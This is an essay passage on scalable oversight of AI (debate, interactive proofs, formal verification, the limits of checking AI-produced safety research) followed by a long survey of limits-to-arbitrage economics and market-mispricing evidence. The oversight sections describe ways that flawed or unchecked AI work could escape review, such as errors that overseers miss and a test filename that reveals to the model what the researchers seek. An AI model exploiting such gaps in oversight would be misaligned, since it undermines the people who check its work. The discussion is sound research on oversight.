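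The building's total is not robust, because a single wrong cost changes it. Guan and colleagues offer no guarantee for such a claim, and prover-estimator debate would tend to reject it even if it were true. Both methods help mainly with the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano had already identified. A long chain of reasoning remains hard to check when a single error would invalidate its conclusion.

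### When the checker makes mistakes

These proofs also assume that whoever makes the final check does so correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a person questions a single AI system about a claim, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks succeed. More checks make it less likely that a false claim gets through, but each one also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

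One example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. If the schedule must satisfy 200 requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. The organizer would need about 600 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, three times as many as it would take to check every requirement once. An organizer who makes a mistake in 2% of checks would almost certainly reject a good schedule over 600 checks.

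Checks that are more likely to expose an error work much better. Each run of Freivalds' test catches a wrong matrix product at least half the time. A person who makes a mistake in 2% of tests and runs five of them will accept a wrong product less than 4% of the time and a right one about 90% of the time. In a similar example, Zhang and colleagues find that a reviewer can meet their targets with five small tests, but not by multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort. This result depends on their assumptions about how tiring each task is. They ran simulations in which one AI model checked another, but did not measure how often people make mistakes.

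### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics is the most favorable case for overseers. The program Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so no one has to guess which step is wrong, however long or confusing the proof is.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI model. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone had yet understood any of the 372 proofs. But the Unique Games proof came with a Lean certificate, so Lean had confirmed it even though the leading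 experts could not yet follow it.

The next month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, also with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. This means roughly that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. A reader still has to check that the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean, and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. If someone had accidentally left multiplication out of the definitions, for example, the theorem would be true but trivial, since nobody can compute a permanent by addition alone, and Lean would still accept it. Both checks are usually far shorter than reading the proof.

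Outside mathematics, writing the statement can be the harder part. A company might ask for a program that sorts its customer list and require only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets that requirement, and Lean could certify that it does. The company would also have to require that the output contain the same names as the input. For a request such as "give sound medical advice", nobody knows how to write all the requirements.

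### When checking is the harder task

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking is not generally easier than producing. It looks easier for problems in NP because computer scientists defined NP as the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that stops after ten steps, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A programmer can hide a security flaw in a large program in an afternoon, but a reviewer has to examine the whole program to be sure it has no flaws.

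An overseer can choose to accept only work that is easy to check. For example, a company could refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof that it stops. The producer then has to find the proof, but the company loses useful programs for which nobody can supply one. How much that loss matters depends on the work. A bank might be willing to reject nine sound designs for its payment system to get one it can verify, but someone who needs an answer to a particular question may have no alternative that is easier to check.

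AI safety research may require answers that overseers can't easily check. One plan is for AI agents to do much of the research needed to make the next generation of models safe. People can check whether an agent's code runs, but it is much harder to judge what an experiment implies about a future model. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster just to see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its behaviour in tests. Experts may disagree about how much that evidence reveals, and they have no known correct answer to check their judgments against.

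Combining results adds another source of error. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, the chance could be as high as 20%. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

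Human researchers make such mistakes too, but there are reasons to expect that AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. They can produce more papers than anyone has time to read, and may eventually use concepts that no person understands.

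Science has often recovered from errors of judgment. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. AI developers may not be able to recover if they release a dangerous model before discovering that its safety assessment was wrong. People can still only predict how often such errors would escape review, which depends on how much of the research they can turn into questions with checkable answers.

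### Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving and Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs, and the listener showed how strongly he disagreed by how high he held his hand. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

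Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment nonprofit Resolution, believes that AI companies' plans might work but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will. He thinks people can usually tell whether a model's work is good, and correct it, until models surpass human intelligence. After that, he expects models to increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

Debate offers a possible answer to Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner in the thirteenth century. The judge would need to understand only the step that the debaters disagreed about, rather than the whole design. For example, they might disagree about whether an evaporating liquid cools whatever it touches, which anyone can test with wet skin on a windy day. But a superhuman plan might not break down into steps like this, or it might have thousands of them and a single fatal error that neither debater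 could find.

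## The view that errors survive when correcting them does not pay

Financial economists have explained why informed traders may not profit from correcting a wrong price, even a badly wrong one. The same theory covers errors that nobody has found because looking for them costs too much.

### Why prices cannot contain all information

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed that traders can't remove every pricing error if information costs money. Take an oil company whose shares are worth $12 if its new well is productive and $8 if it is dry. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the shares trade at $10. A geologist's report that settles the question costs $5,000. A trader who learns from it that the well is productive and buys 10,000 shares at $10 makes $20,000 before paying for the report. But if the price jumps to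 $12 as soon as the first informed order arrives, the trader makes nothing on the shares and loses the $5,000, while everyone else learns the news for free by watching the price.

In such a market nobody would buy the report. The price would then stay at $10 whatever the geologist had found, so the report would become worth buying. The market therefore can't settle down with or without informed traders.

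Grossman and Stiglitz resolve this paradox by adding noise. In their model, the number of shares for sale varies for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, for example because a large shareholder needs cash. When the price rises, onlookers can't tell whether someone has read a good report or fewer shares are for sale. They learn only part of what the informed traders know, so the informed traders can still buy below the true value. More traders pay for the report until the gain from it just covers its cost, a result Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

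They also calculate how much information stays out of the price. If R is the correlation between the price and the information for sale, then as long as some traders buy the information and others don't:

1 − R² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

Here c is the cost of the information, a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance in the asset's payoff that the information predicts, divided by the variance that nobody can predict. With a = 1, n = 1 and c = 0.05, about 10.5% of the information stays out of the price. Halving the cost cuts this to about 5.1%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes prices harder to read, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders do research, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

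After paying for their research, informed traders are no better off than the others. The price is therefore wrong, and anyone can pay to learn more about its error, but nobody profits after costs. Grossman and Stiglitz assumed that a trader's willingness to take a given risk doesn't change with wealth. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) instead assumes that richer traders take proportionally larger risks, and finds that prices then leave out part of the information even when there is no noise.

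### A wrong price that informed traders leave alone

In this model, the cost of research limits how large the errors can be. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) removes that cost. Its informed traders know exactly what an asset is worth and still leave it mispriced because of noise traders. De Long and colleagues use this term for people who trade on mistaken beliefs, while Dow and Gorton use it for anyone who trades for reasons other than information, which would include the shareholder who needs cash.

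In their model, two assets pay the same guaranteed dividend, r, in every period forever. People can always exchange a unit of the safe asset for one unit of goods, so its price is always 1. The other asset has a fixed supply of one unit per person, and its price depends on what buyers will pay. Since it pays the same dividends, it should also cost 1. Investors live for two periods, buying when young and having to sell when old to the next generation at whatever price it offers.

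A share μ of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge the next period's price by an amount ρ. Each generation's ρ is a new random draw from a bell curve with mean ρ* and standard deviation σ. The other investors have correct beliefs, though they can't predict the next draw. Everyone dislikes risk equally, to a degree γ. The price at which demand equals supply is:

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

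The 1 is the asset's true value, and the other terms are the effects of noise traders. Suppose r = 0.05, μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and γ = 1.

The term μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) is the effect of the current generation's mood on the price. If noise traders are right on average but this generation overestimates the next price by 0.1, the price rises by about 0.05. An equally pessimistic generation lowers it by the same amount.

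The term μρ*/r is the effect of lasting optimism or pessimism on the price. If noise traders overestimate the next price by 0.01 on average, the price rises by 0.10. The rise is ten times the mistake because today's buyers expect to sell to optimists, who will expect to do the same.

De Long and colleagues call the last term the heart of the model. It lowers the price even if noise traders are right both on average and in the present generation, so that ρ* and ρ are both zero. With the numbers above, it is about 0.09, so an asset worth 1 sells for 0.91. The asset's dividends carry no risk, and everyone trading today has correct beliefs. The price is low because buyers don't know what noise traders will believe when it is time to sell. The selling price has a standard deviation of about 0.048. To accept that risk, buyers require an extra return of about 0.0045 per period, and at 5% interest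 a payment of 0.0045 in every future period is worth 0.09 today.

An informed investor who buys at 0.91 therefore has a good bet that can still lose money. If the next generation is pessimistic by two standard deviations, the price falls to 0.81. Even after collecting the dividend, the investor has lost about 5%, while the safe asset would have gained 5%. Wider swings in mood deter informed investors more, and doubling σ quadruples the discount.

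People who doubt that mispricing can last often compare it to dollar bills lying on the ground, which smart traders would soon pick up. *Investor Psychology and Asset Pricing* answers that prices reflect a weighted average of rational and irrational traders' beliefs, as long as both groups can bear significant risk. In the formula above, the weight on the noise traders' mistakes is their share of the population, μ.

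Large errors can also offer little profit. If pessimism fades by a tenth each year, a price that is 0.15 too low will recover by only 0.015 on average in the next year, while a change of mood could easily move it by 0.05 in either direction. An informed trader may therefore have little reason to bet on a correction, even when certain that the price is wrong.

### Why mistaken traders can earn more than informed ones

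In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that traders who push prices away from their true value could not matter for long. They have to buy when prices are high and sell when prices are low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually drop out of the market.

De Long and colleagues accept that noise traders have bad timing, since each of them buys most when the others are buying too. Their optimism also raises the price they pay, which lowers their return. But two other effects raise their return. Noise traders who overestimate the return hold more of the risky asset, so they collect more of the extra return it pays for its risk. Informed investors also bet against them less because the noise traders' moods make the asset risky.

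In the first example, noise traders earn less, so Friedman is right. The formula for the difference in returns implies that they can earn more only if they are optimistic on average, but not too optimistic, and γμσ is greater than (1 + r)². They do earn more, for instance, if γ = 200, σ = 0.02 and ρ* = 0.06, with μ and r unchanged. The price then averages about 0.87, and each noise trader holds 1.83 units on average, compared with 0.17 for each informed investor. Noise traders earn about 0.0087 per period more than the safe asset would have paid them, and informed investors earn about 0.0038 more.

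With these numbers, everyone is 200 times as averse to risk as in the first example, so the result shows that mistaken traders can earn more than others, not that they usually do. The noise traders are also worse off by their own standards, because the extra income doesn't make up for the extra risk. De Long and colleagues concede that a high average could come from a few very rich noise traders and a great many poor ones.

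Noise traders can come to dominate the market if newcomers copy whichever group has recently earned more and ignore the risk it took. If newcomers allow for the risk, the noise traders' share falls towards zero. De Long and colleagues think that many investors ignore the risk and attribute high returns to skill. If so, a trader's profits are poor evidence that their beliefs are correct.

### Doubts about the noise trader model

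The price of 0.91 depends on the asset having no final date. If everyone knew that each unit would be exchanged for one unit of goods in ten years, nobody could doubt its value in the ninth year, and informed traders would bet without limit until the price was right. Traders in the eighth year could then rely on the price in the ninth, and so on back to the present. De Long and colleagues reply that assets with uncertain dividends, which include most shares, remain risky even if they have a final date.

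Loewenstein and Willard (2006), in *The Limits of Investor Behavior*, found a problem with the original model's safe asset, which people can create and withdraw in unlimited amounts at a fixed interest rate. The model also lets the price of the risky asset fall below zero. Loewenstein and Willard proved that the two assets must have the same price if the market determines the interest rate, or if owners of the risky asset can't lose more than they put in and withdrawals from the safe one are limited. According to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), they also found that supply and demand do not match in some of the original model's markets.

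In *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of the theory, Gromb and Vayanos (2010) accept that the price gap between identical assets may disappear under more realistic assumptions. They keep the broader point that unpredictable demand deters anyone who may have to sell soon. They also note that such demand can move a price away from an asset's true value even when nobody has misjudged that value. For example, a fund that tracks a share index has to buy whatever enters the index, and a pension fund may have to buy certain bonds to comply with the law.

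### Betting with other people's money

Investors in the noise trader model have to sell early because their lives are short. In Shleifer and Vishny's more realistic account, arbitrageurs may have to sell early because most of them manage other people's money. In their example of German bond contracts, the arbitrageur deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges and waits for the prices to meet. If the more expensive contract first rises by another 5,000 marks, the arbitrageur must pay 5,000 marks at once. The prices will still meet eventually, but an arbitrageur who can't find the money has to close the trade at a loss.

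Shleifer and Vishny's model has three periods and one asset, whose true value V is known only to arbitrageurs. In period 3 everyone learns V, and the price equals it. Before that, noise traders are too pessimistic. They spend V − S₁ on the asset in period 1 and V − S₂ in period 2, where S₁ and S₂ measure their pessimism. Arbitrageurs start with funds of F₁ and invest D₁ of it. There is one unit of the asset, so its price is the total amount that the two groups spend:

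p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

If the price is still too low in period 2, arbitrageurs invest all the money they have left, F₂, because they know that the price is about to rise to V. How much they have left depends on how they have done so far:

F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of their investment they have lost. If a = 1, their funds shrink by the amount of the loss. If a is greater than 1, their investors also take money out.

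In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, V = 1, S₁ = 0.3 and a = 1.2, and arbitrageurs invest all 0.2 of their funds at the start. The price in period 1 is 0.90, so a buyer who can wait until period 3 is sure to earn 11%. Then pessimism deepens to S₂ = 0.4. Because the price and the arbitrageurs' funds depend on each other, both fall, the price to about 0.76 and the funds to about 0.16. A buyer would now earn 31% by period 3, but arbitrageurs have less money to invest and even reduce their holdings slightly, from 0.222 units to 0.214.

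The table shows what happens in period 2 if a changes and the other numbers stay the same. When a is 0, arbitrageurs can replace everything they lose.

| a | Funds left | Price | Return to a buyer who waits for period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 39% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 67% |

The noise traders' deeper pessimism causes most of the fall from 0.90 to 0.76. It would have lowered the price to 0.80 even if arbitrageurs had kept all their funds. At a = 1.2, withdrawals account for less than 0.01 of the fall. They matter far more when investors are more nervous, and at a = 3 the arbitrageurs have nothing left. Withdrawals also make the market more fragile. At a = 1.2, each further 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by almost 0.014.

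Arbitrageurs who foresee a further fall in price may hold back some money. In this example, they invest everything in period 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 35%. If that chance is 50%, they invest 0.174 and hold the rest in cash. The price in period 1 is then 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the error is larger even before anyone has lost or withdrawn money.

All of this is consistent with Friedman's claim that informed traders make money on average. In Shleifer and Vishny's model they do, and they usually push prices towards the true value. But they correct prices least when the error is greatest, because they have just lost money.

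### Why investors withdraw

Shleifer and Vishny assume that the investors are fully rational, even though they withdraw money just before a gain of 31%. The investors don't know V and can't understand the strategy, so, like other overseers of specialists, they have to judge the manager by results. A loss may be due to chance, deeper pessimism among noise traders, or a poor manager.

In a hypothetical example, half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers have a bad year 30% of the time and unskilled ones 60% of the time. At first, an investor expects a return of 18% from a skilled manager and a loss of 4% from an unskilled one, which averages to a 7% return. She could get 5% elsewhere, so she stays. Then the manager has a bad year, and the chance that he is skilled drops from one half to one third. The mispricing has also grown, so a skilled manager can now expect 22%. Weighted by the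 new odds, her expected return is only about 4.7%, so she does better to leave, even though the manager's prospects have improved if he is skilled.

If she had known that he was skilled, the same loss would have been a reason to give him more money. She withdrew money because she could not judge his work, so withdrawals should be smaller where investors can judge better. Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to withdraw money faster from young funds than from those with a long record. The established funds then have more to invest when prices are furthest from their true value, and earn more in the long run.

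The manager could try to explain the strategy, but he may want to keep it secret from competitors, and the investor would struggle to tell a sound explanation from a plausible one. He could offer to cover part of any further loss, but a manager who has just lost money often can't afford to, and unskilled managers can make the same offer if they have little of their own to lose. A fund can also forbid withdrawals for a few years. Shleifer and Vishny think such rules are uncommon because they can leave investors stuck with a bad manager.

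Even a fund with loyal investors may have to sell. Lenders usually want their money back as soon as the assets securing a loan lose too much value. A manager who doubts a trader's ability may order the trader to close a losing position. And arbitrageurs who merely fear withdrawals may sell early to avoid a worse loss.

### Four kinds of cost

Gromb and Vayanos sort the obstacles to arbitrage into four groups: risk, the cost of selling short, limits on borrowing, and limits on raising money from investors. They add each to a simple model in which outside investors suddenly want more of an asset and arbitrageurs supply it by selling short.

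Risk includes both bad news about the asset itself and further shifts in demand. Arbitrageurs can reduce it by buying a similar asset whose price is right, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If outside investors want u extra units, the price becomes:

p = d + ασ²(1 − k²)u

In this formula, d is the asset's expected payoff, σ is now the standard deviation of that payoff, α is the arbitrageurs' aversion to risk, and k is the correlation between the two assets' payoffs. Suppose that d = 100, σ = 20, α = 0.01 and u = 1. If there is no similar asset, k is 0 and the price rises to 104. With a correlation of 0.9, the price rises only to 100.76, and with an identical asset it doesn't rise at all. This agrees with Shleifer and Vishny's observation that arbitrage is common in bonds, whose payments traders can compare closely, and rarer in shares.

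Selling short also costs money. If borrowing an asset costs 3 per unit, its price can stay at 103 while an identical asset sells for 100, because anyone who bets on the difference pays as much as they gain. As with the houses in the boom town, this cost only prevents the correction of prices that are too high.

Limits on borrowing can keep a price wrong even when betting against it is free of risk. In a simple example, two identical assets will both pay the same amount, which averages 100 and can be anywhere from 80 to 120. Outside investors want 1,000 extra units of one of them. For each unit, arbitrageurs sell that asset short and buy the other, which exactly cancels the risk. But lenders treat the two halves of the trade separately and demand a deposit to cover the largest possible loss on each. At a price of 100, the deposit is 20 for the unit sold and 20 for the unit bought, or 40,000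 for all 1,000 units. Arbitrageurs who have 40,000 can keep both prices at 100. If they have only 30,000, the price of the asset in demand rises to 110, because at that price the deposit for each unit sold falls to 10 and they can afford the whole trade.

Losses tighten these limits. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) summarizes later models in which arbitrageurs who reach their borrowing limit have to sell, which pushes prices down further and tightens the limit again. Arbitrageurs who hold several assets may sell all of them, which spreads the error to assets that had nothing wrong with them.

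Shleifer and Vishny describe the limit on money from investors. Gromb and Vayanos point out that economists usually allow for either borrowing or outside investors and rule out the other, although the limits on both arise because lenders and investors can't fully trust or judge the people who use their money. They would like future models to derive both limits from that problem.

### Patient capital and many small traders

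One objection is that someone who never has to sell could correct these errors at no risk, and De Long and colleagues agree. In their model, an investor who lived for ever could sell short a unit of the safe asset for 1, buy a unit of the other asset for 0.91 and keep the 0.09. The dividends from the asset bought would always cover those owed on the asset sold short. Enough investors like this would raise the price of the second asset to 1.

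Investors with long but finite horizons would also help correct the error. In the first example, someone who buys at 0.91 receives about 0.0045 more in each period than the same money would earn in the safe asset. The selling price has a standard deviation of 0.048 however long the investor waits. The additional income is about a tenth of that standard deviation after one period and nearly twice it after 20, even without interest. Over 20 periods, the investor has also had 20 chances to sell at a good price.

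In practice, the price may take longer to recover than any investor can wait. If moods last for decades, 20 years is a short time, and the company's prospects may change in the meantime. A strategy that pays off over five years can do badly over one. Shleifer and Vishny report that buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets had beaten the main American share index in only about 60% of one-year periods. Few fund managers can risk trailing the index in four years out of ten if their investors judge them every year.

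Some arbitrageurs have money that nobody can withdraw. Shleifer and Vishny accept that enough of them could stop a fall in prices, so that other arbitrageurs would no longer have to sell. But they expect most of these arbitrageurs to have invested already by the time an error becomes extreme. Outsiders have plenty of money, but they know little about the market and would have trouble persuading anyone to back them. Having patient investors isn't enough either. In the table above, nobody withdraws anything when a = 0, and the price still falls to 0.80 because arbitrageurs have only 0.2 to spend.

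Another objection is that a million small traders could each bet a little against every error. None of them would risk much, so they would not need to borrow or fear a bad year. Someone who divides their money equally among 100 unrelated errors faces only a tenth of the risk of betting it all on one. De Long and colleagues accept this for mistakes about individual companies, but say that their result needs noise traders whose moods affect the whole market at once, since spreading money across many bets does not help if every price falls together.

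Shleifer and Vishny answer that millions of small traders don't usually know about the error. A few specialists do, but they can't spread their risk because they concentrate on one market. By the same reasoning, an error should shrink once enough people understand it. They concede this and say their theory fits new and difficult opportunities better than well-known ones. They expect this to happen slowly, particularly when profits are irregular and take years to arrive.

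One reason for the delay is that traders have to establish that a pattern is real. If a rule for predicting whether a share will rise or fall is right 52% of the time and makes one prediction per trading day, it would need 2,500 predictions, or about ten years, for its record to be two standard errors better than chance. If the pattern fades after five years, traders may never have good enough evidence to bet on it. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026) builds this limit into a model of competing arbitrageurs. They enter only when a pattern lasts long enough to provide reliable evidence, and their trading then shortens its life. As research gets cheaper, more of them enter, but the remaining evidence falls only to the minimum needed to confirm the pattern. Patterns that never provide that much evidence attract no arbitrageurs, however cheap research becomes.

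## How large market errors are and how long they last

To measure an error in a price, an economist needs to know the right price. If technology shares look expensive compared with oil shares, either the market or the economist's estimate of what the shares are worth may be wrong. Economists can avoid this problem by comparing two claims on the same future payments, which should have the same price however large the payments turn out to be.

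### Palm and 3Com

*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes the best-known case. The American company 3Com sold computer network equipment and owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its shareholders by the end of the year, at a rate of about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying about 1.525 Palm shares, plus a piece of a profitable business that held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

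At the end of the first day, a Palm share cost $95.06 and a 3Com share cost $81.81. Subtracting the Palm shares from the price of 3Com gives the implied value of everything else that 3Com owned:

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −63.16

That is minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion for the whole company. A negative value can't be right, since a shareholder never has to pay to get rid of a share. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* discussed the discrepancy the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

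In theory, an arbitrageur could buy one 3Com share, sell 1.525 Palm shares short and keep the $63 difference. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the arbitrageur would use them to repay the lender and keep a share in the rest of 3Com at no cost.

Lamont and Thaler searched for similar cases and found 18 American companies that sold part of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and announced plans to distribute the rest soon. In six of them, the implied value of the parent's other business was clearly negative at some point. The last column below shows how much more the parent's shares returned than the subsidiary's, from the first day of negative value until the day before the distribution. Xpedior's shares were never distributed because another company bought its parent, so that pair's period ends with the takeover.

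| Parent and subsidiary | Lowest implied value per parent share | Trading day on which it first turned positive | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Computers and UBID | −$74.81 | 114 | 47% |
| HNC and Retek | −$49.01 | 50 | 13% |
| Daisytek and PFSWeb | −$13.72 | 82 | 31% |
| Metamor and Xpedior | −$5.26 | 5 | 41% |
| 3Com and Palm | −$63.16 | 48 | 44% |
| Methode and Stratos | −$20.95 | 133 | 20% |

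Few arbitrageurs could collect these returns, because they could not borrow enough shares to sell. Only 5% of Palm's shares were publicly traded, and small investors held many of those through brokers that were not set up to lend them. At the first monthly count, short sellers had sold 19% of the publicly traded shares. The figure was 45% a month later and 148% by mid-July. It can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short sellers brought more shares to market, the implied value of 3Com's other business rose.

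Option prices show how hard it was to bet against Palm. A trader can copy a short sale without borrowing anything by combining options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a set date. On 17 March a Palm share cost $55.25, but a trader who used options to bet against Palm until November in effect sold it for only $39.12. Using option prices for Palm, Lamont and Thaler valued 3Com's other business at $1.56 a share, compared with minus $16.26 using share prices from the same day. The cost of betting on the error took up nearly all of the profit.

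### Were Palm's buyers mistaken?

Short-selling costs explain why arbitrageurs didn't correct the price, but not why anyone paid it. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that buyers need not have been irrational. The owner of a publicly traded Palm share could lend it to short sellers for a fee, while 3Com could not lend the shares it held. In one example, a traded share costs $100 and earns $28 in lending fees before the distribution, so the same share inside 3Com is worth $72. In their data from a large broker, the fee was about 25% a year in April and early May 2000 and about 50% after that. Buyers also had reason to doubt that 3Com would go through with the distribution. In an earlier study of 84 companies with negative implied values, the prices never converged in 30% of cases.

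Lending fees could explain a good part of the gap. Even if the rest of 3Com had been worthless, a Palm share held through 3Com cost $53.65 at the first day's prices, 44% less than one bought directly. Over the nine months to December, fees of 25% a year would explain less than half of that difference. Fees of 60%, the highest rate that Cherkes and colleagues report, would explain about all of it.

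However, not every owner can collect a lending fee. Each time an owner lends a share, the short seller sells it to somebody else, so every share the company issued ends up with someone who isn't lending it. At the peak, these owners held $2.5 billion worth of Palm. Cherkes and colleagues call this the one remaining puzzle and suggest that these owners doubted the distribution would happen. But Lamont and Thaler had pointed out that investors could also buy Palm through options, which did not depend on the distribution. On 17 March, buying through options cost 23% less than buying the share and holding it until November. They suggest, as one plausible explanation, that Palm's buyers didn't know about the cheaper alternative.

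Those owners were also best placed to profit from the error, since they did not need to borrow shares. Like the homeowner in a boom town, they could act on it, while most fund managers could not. On the first day, someone with a Palm share could have sold it for $95 and spent $54 on about two thirds of a 3Com share. If the distribution went ahead, they would get their Palm share back and still have $41 and a small piece of 3Com.

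### Royal Dutch and Shell

Royal Dutch and Shell shares were also mispriced, but unlike with Palm, there was no date by which the error was expected to be corrected. The two companies, one Dutch and one British, ran their oil business as a single enterprise and split its income 60:40, so Royal Dutch should have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. Between 1980 and the mid-1990s, its market value relative to Shell's ranged from about 35% below that level to about 15% above it.

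Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, tested possible reasons for such gaps, including voting rights, exchange rates and the timing of dividends. Only differences in investors' taxes helped explain the gaps, and they accounted for only some of the facts. Each twin's price also tended to move with the stock market where it traded most. When New York rose, for example, Royal Dutch tended to gain on Shell, although both shares were claims on the same oil business. This could mean that local investors' moods affect prices, as in the noise trader model, or that something keeps investors in one country from buying in another.

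De Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal examined what a trader could have earned from pairs of this kind in *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual-listed companies*. The main obstacle was the wait for the prices to meet, which in some pairs would have lasted almost nine years. Closing a 15% gap over nine years returns about 1.6% a year, and the gap may first widen enough to force the trader to sell.

### What happens to an anomaly after publication

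Twin shares are rare, and most suspected pricing errors are statistical patterns, such as the tendency of companies that issue new shares to perform worse than others afterwards. Economists call such a pattern an anomaly if it has predicted stock returns beyond what standard measures of risk explain. Researchers can't check an anomaly by subtracting one price from another, but they can see whether it continues after it is published.

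McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* examines 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they ranked American shares, bought the fifth that the original study expected to do best and sold short the fifth it expected to do worst. They compared the monthly returns in three periods: the years the original study covered (about 27 years on average), the time between the end of those data and publication (a little under five years on average), and the time after publication (13 years on average).

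In the original data, the average predictor earned 0.58% a month, or about $7 a year on $100 bought and $100 sold short. The return was 26% lower than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication, or about $3 a year.

McLean and Pontiff use the first fall, of 26%, to estimate the most that luck could have contributed to the original return. Researchers examine many patterns and publish those that worked, so some published patterns worked only by chance. Any part of the return that came from luck would vanish once the original data ended. Luck may not account for the whole fall, since some traders read early drafts or find the pattern themselves, and their trading also lowers the return. Luck and similar statistical biases should therefore explain at most 26% of the original return.

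Publication doesn't change how much of the original result was luck, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points (58 minus 26) to traders who learned about the pattern from the published article. This is a minimum for the effect of informed trading, which may also have caused part of the first fall. The further fall also counts against the idea that the returns were simply a fair reward for risk, because investors already paid to bear a risk would have no reason to change their behaviour when an academic described it.

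McLean and Pontiff also tested whether markets had simply become more efficient in those years, as computers made trading cheaper. They compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month, which removes anything that affected them all at once. The fall after publication was still 53%. They also found signs that investors were trading on the published predictors. After publication, people traded the shares in these portfolios more, and short selling increased in the shares that were predicted to do badly. The returns of newly published predictors also began to move more like those of predictors already in print, as one would expect if the same funds were trading on both.

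The correction was slow. In the first two years after publication, returns were no lower than just before it. The largest falls came in the third and fourth years. After the fifth year, more than a third of the original return remained, and McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that publication had eliminated it.

After publication, more of the return survived in shares that are costly to arbitrage, such as those that belong to small companies, are seldom traded, or have prices that swing for company-specific reasons. Informed traders bet less on such shares. But predictors involving these shares also tended to earn more before publication. The comparison therefore shows that a larger error remained where arbitrage was costly, but it does not by itself show that publication had less effect there.

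### Luck, trading or the passage of time

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, asked which features of a strategy predict how much its performance will fall after publication. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and measured their Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk by dividing the return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of the return. The strategies averaged 0.98 in their original data and lost a little under half of that after publication. For comparison, Lamont and Thaler's figures for the American stock market from 1927 to 2001 imply a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.4.

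Falck and colleagues tested some features that measured how easily traders could exploit a strategy, such as whether it used the shares of large companies. Other features were signs of overfitting, which means tailoring a rule so closely to past data that it captures accidents as well as real patterns. To detect overfitting, the researchers counted the operations in a strategy's formula and checked how much its past performance changed when they removed either a random tenth of the shares or the 0.1% of observations that had helped it most.

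Signs of overfitting explained about 15% of the differences in decay between strategies, and ease of trading added almost nothing to that. Year of publication was the best single predictor, explaining 30%. Each year's newly published strategies lost about five percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the previous year's. Researchers may have run out of real patterns and been publishing more chance ones, or traders may have become quicker to act on published research.

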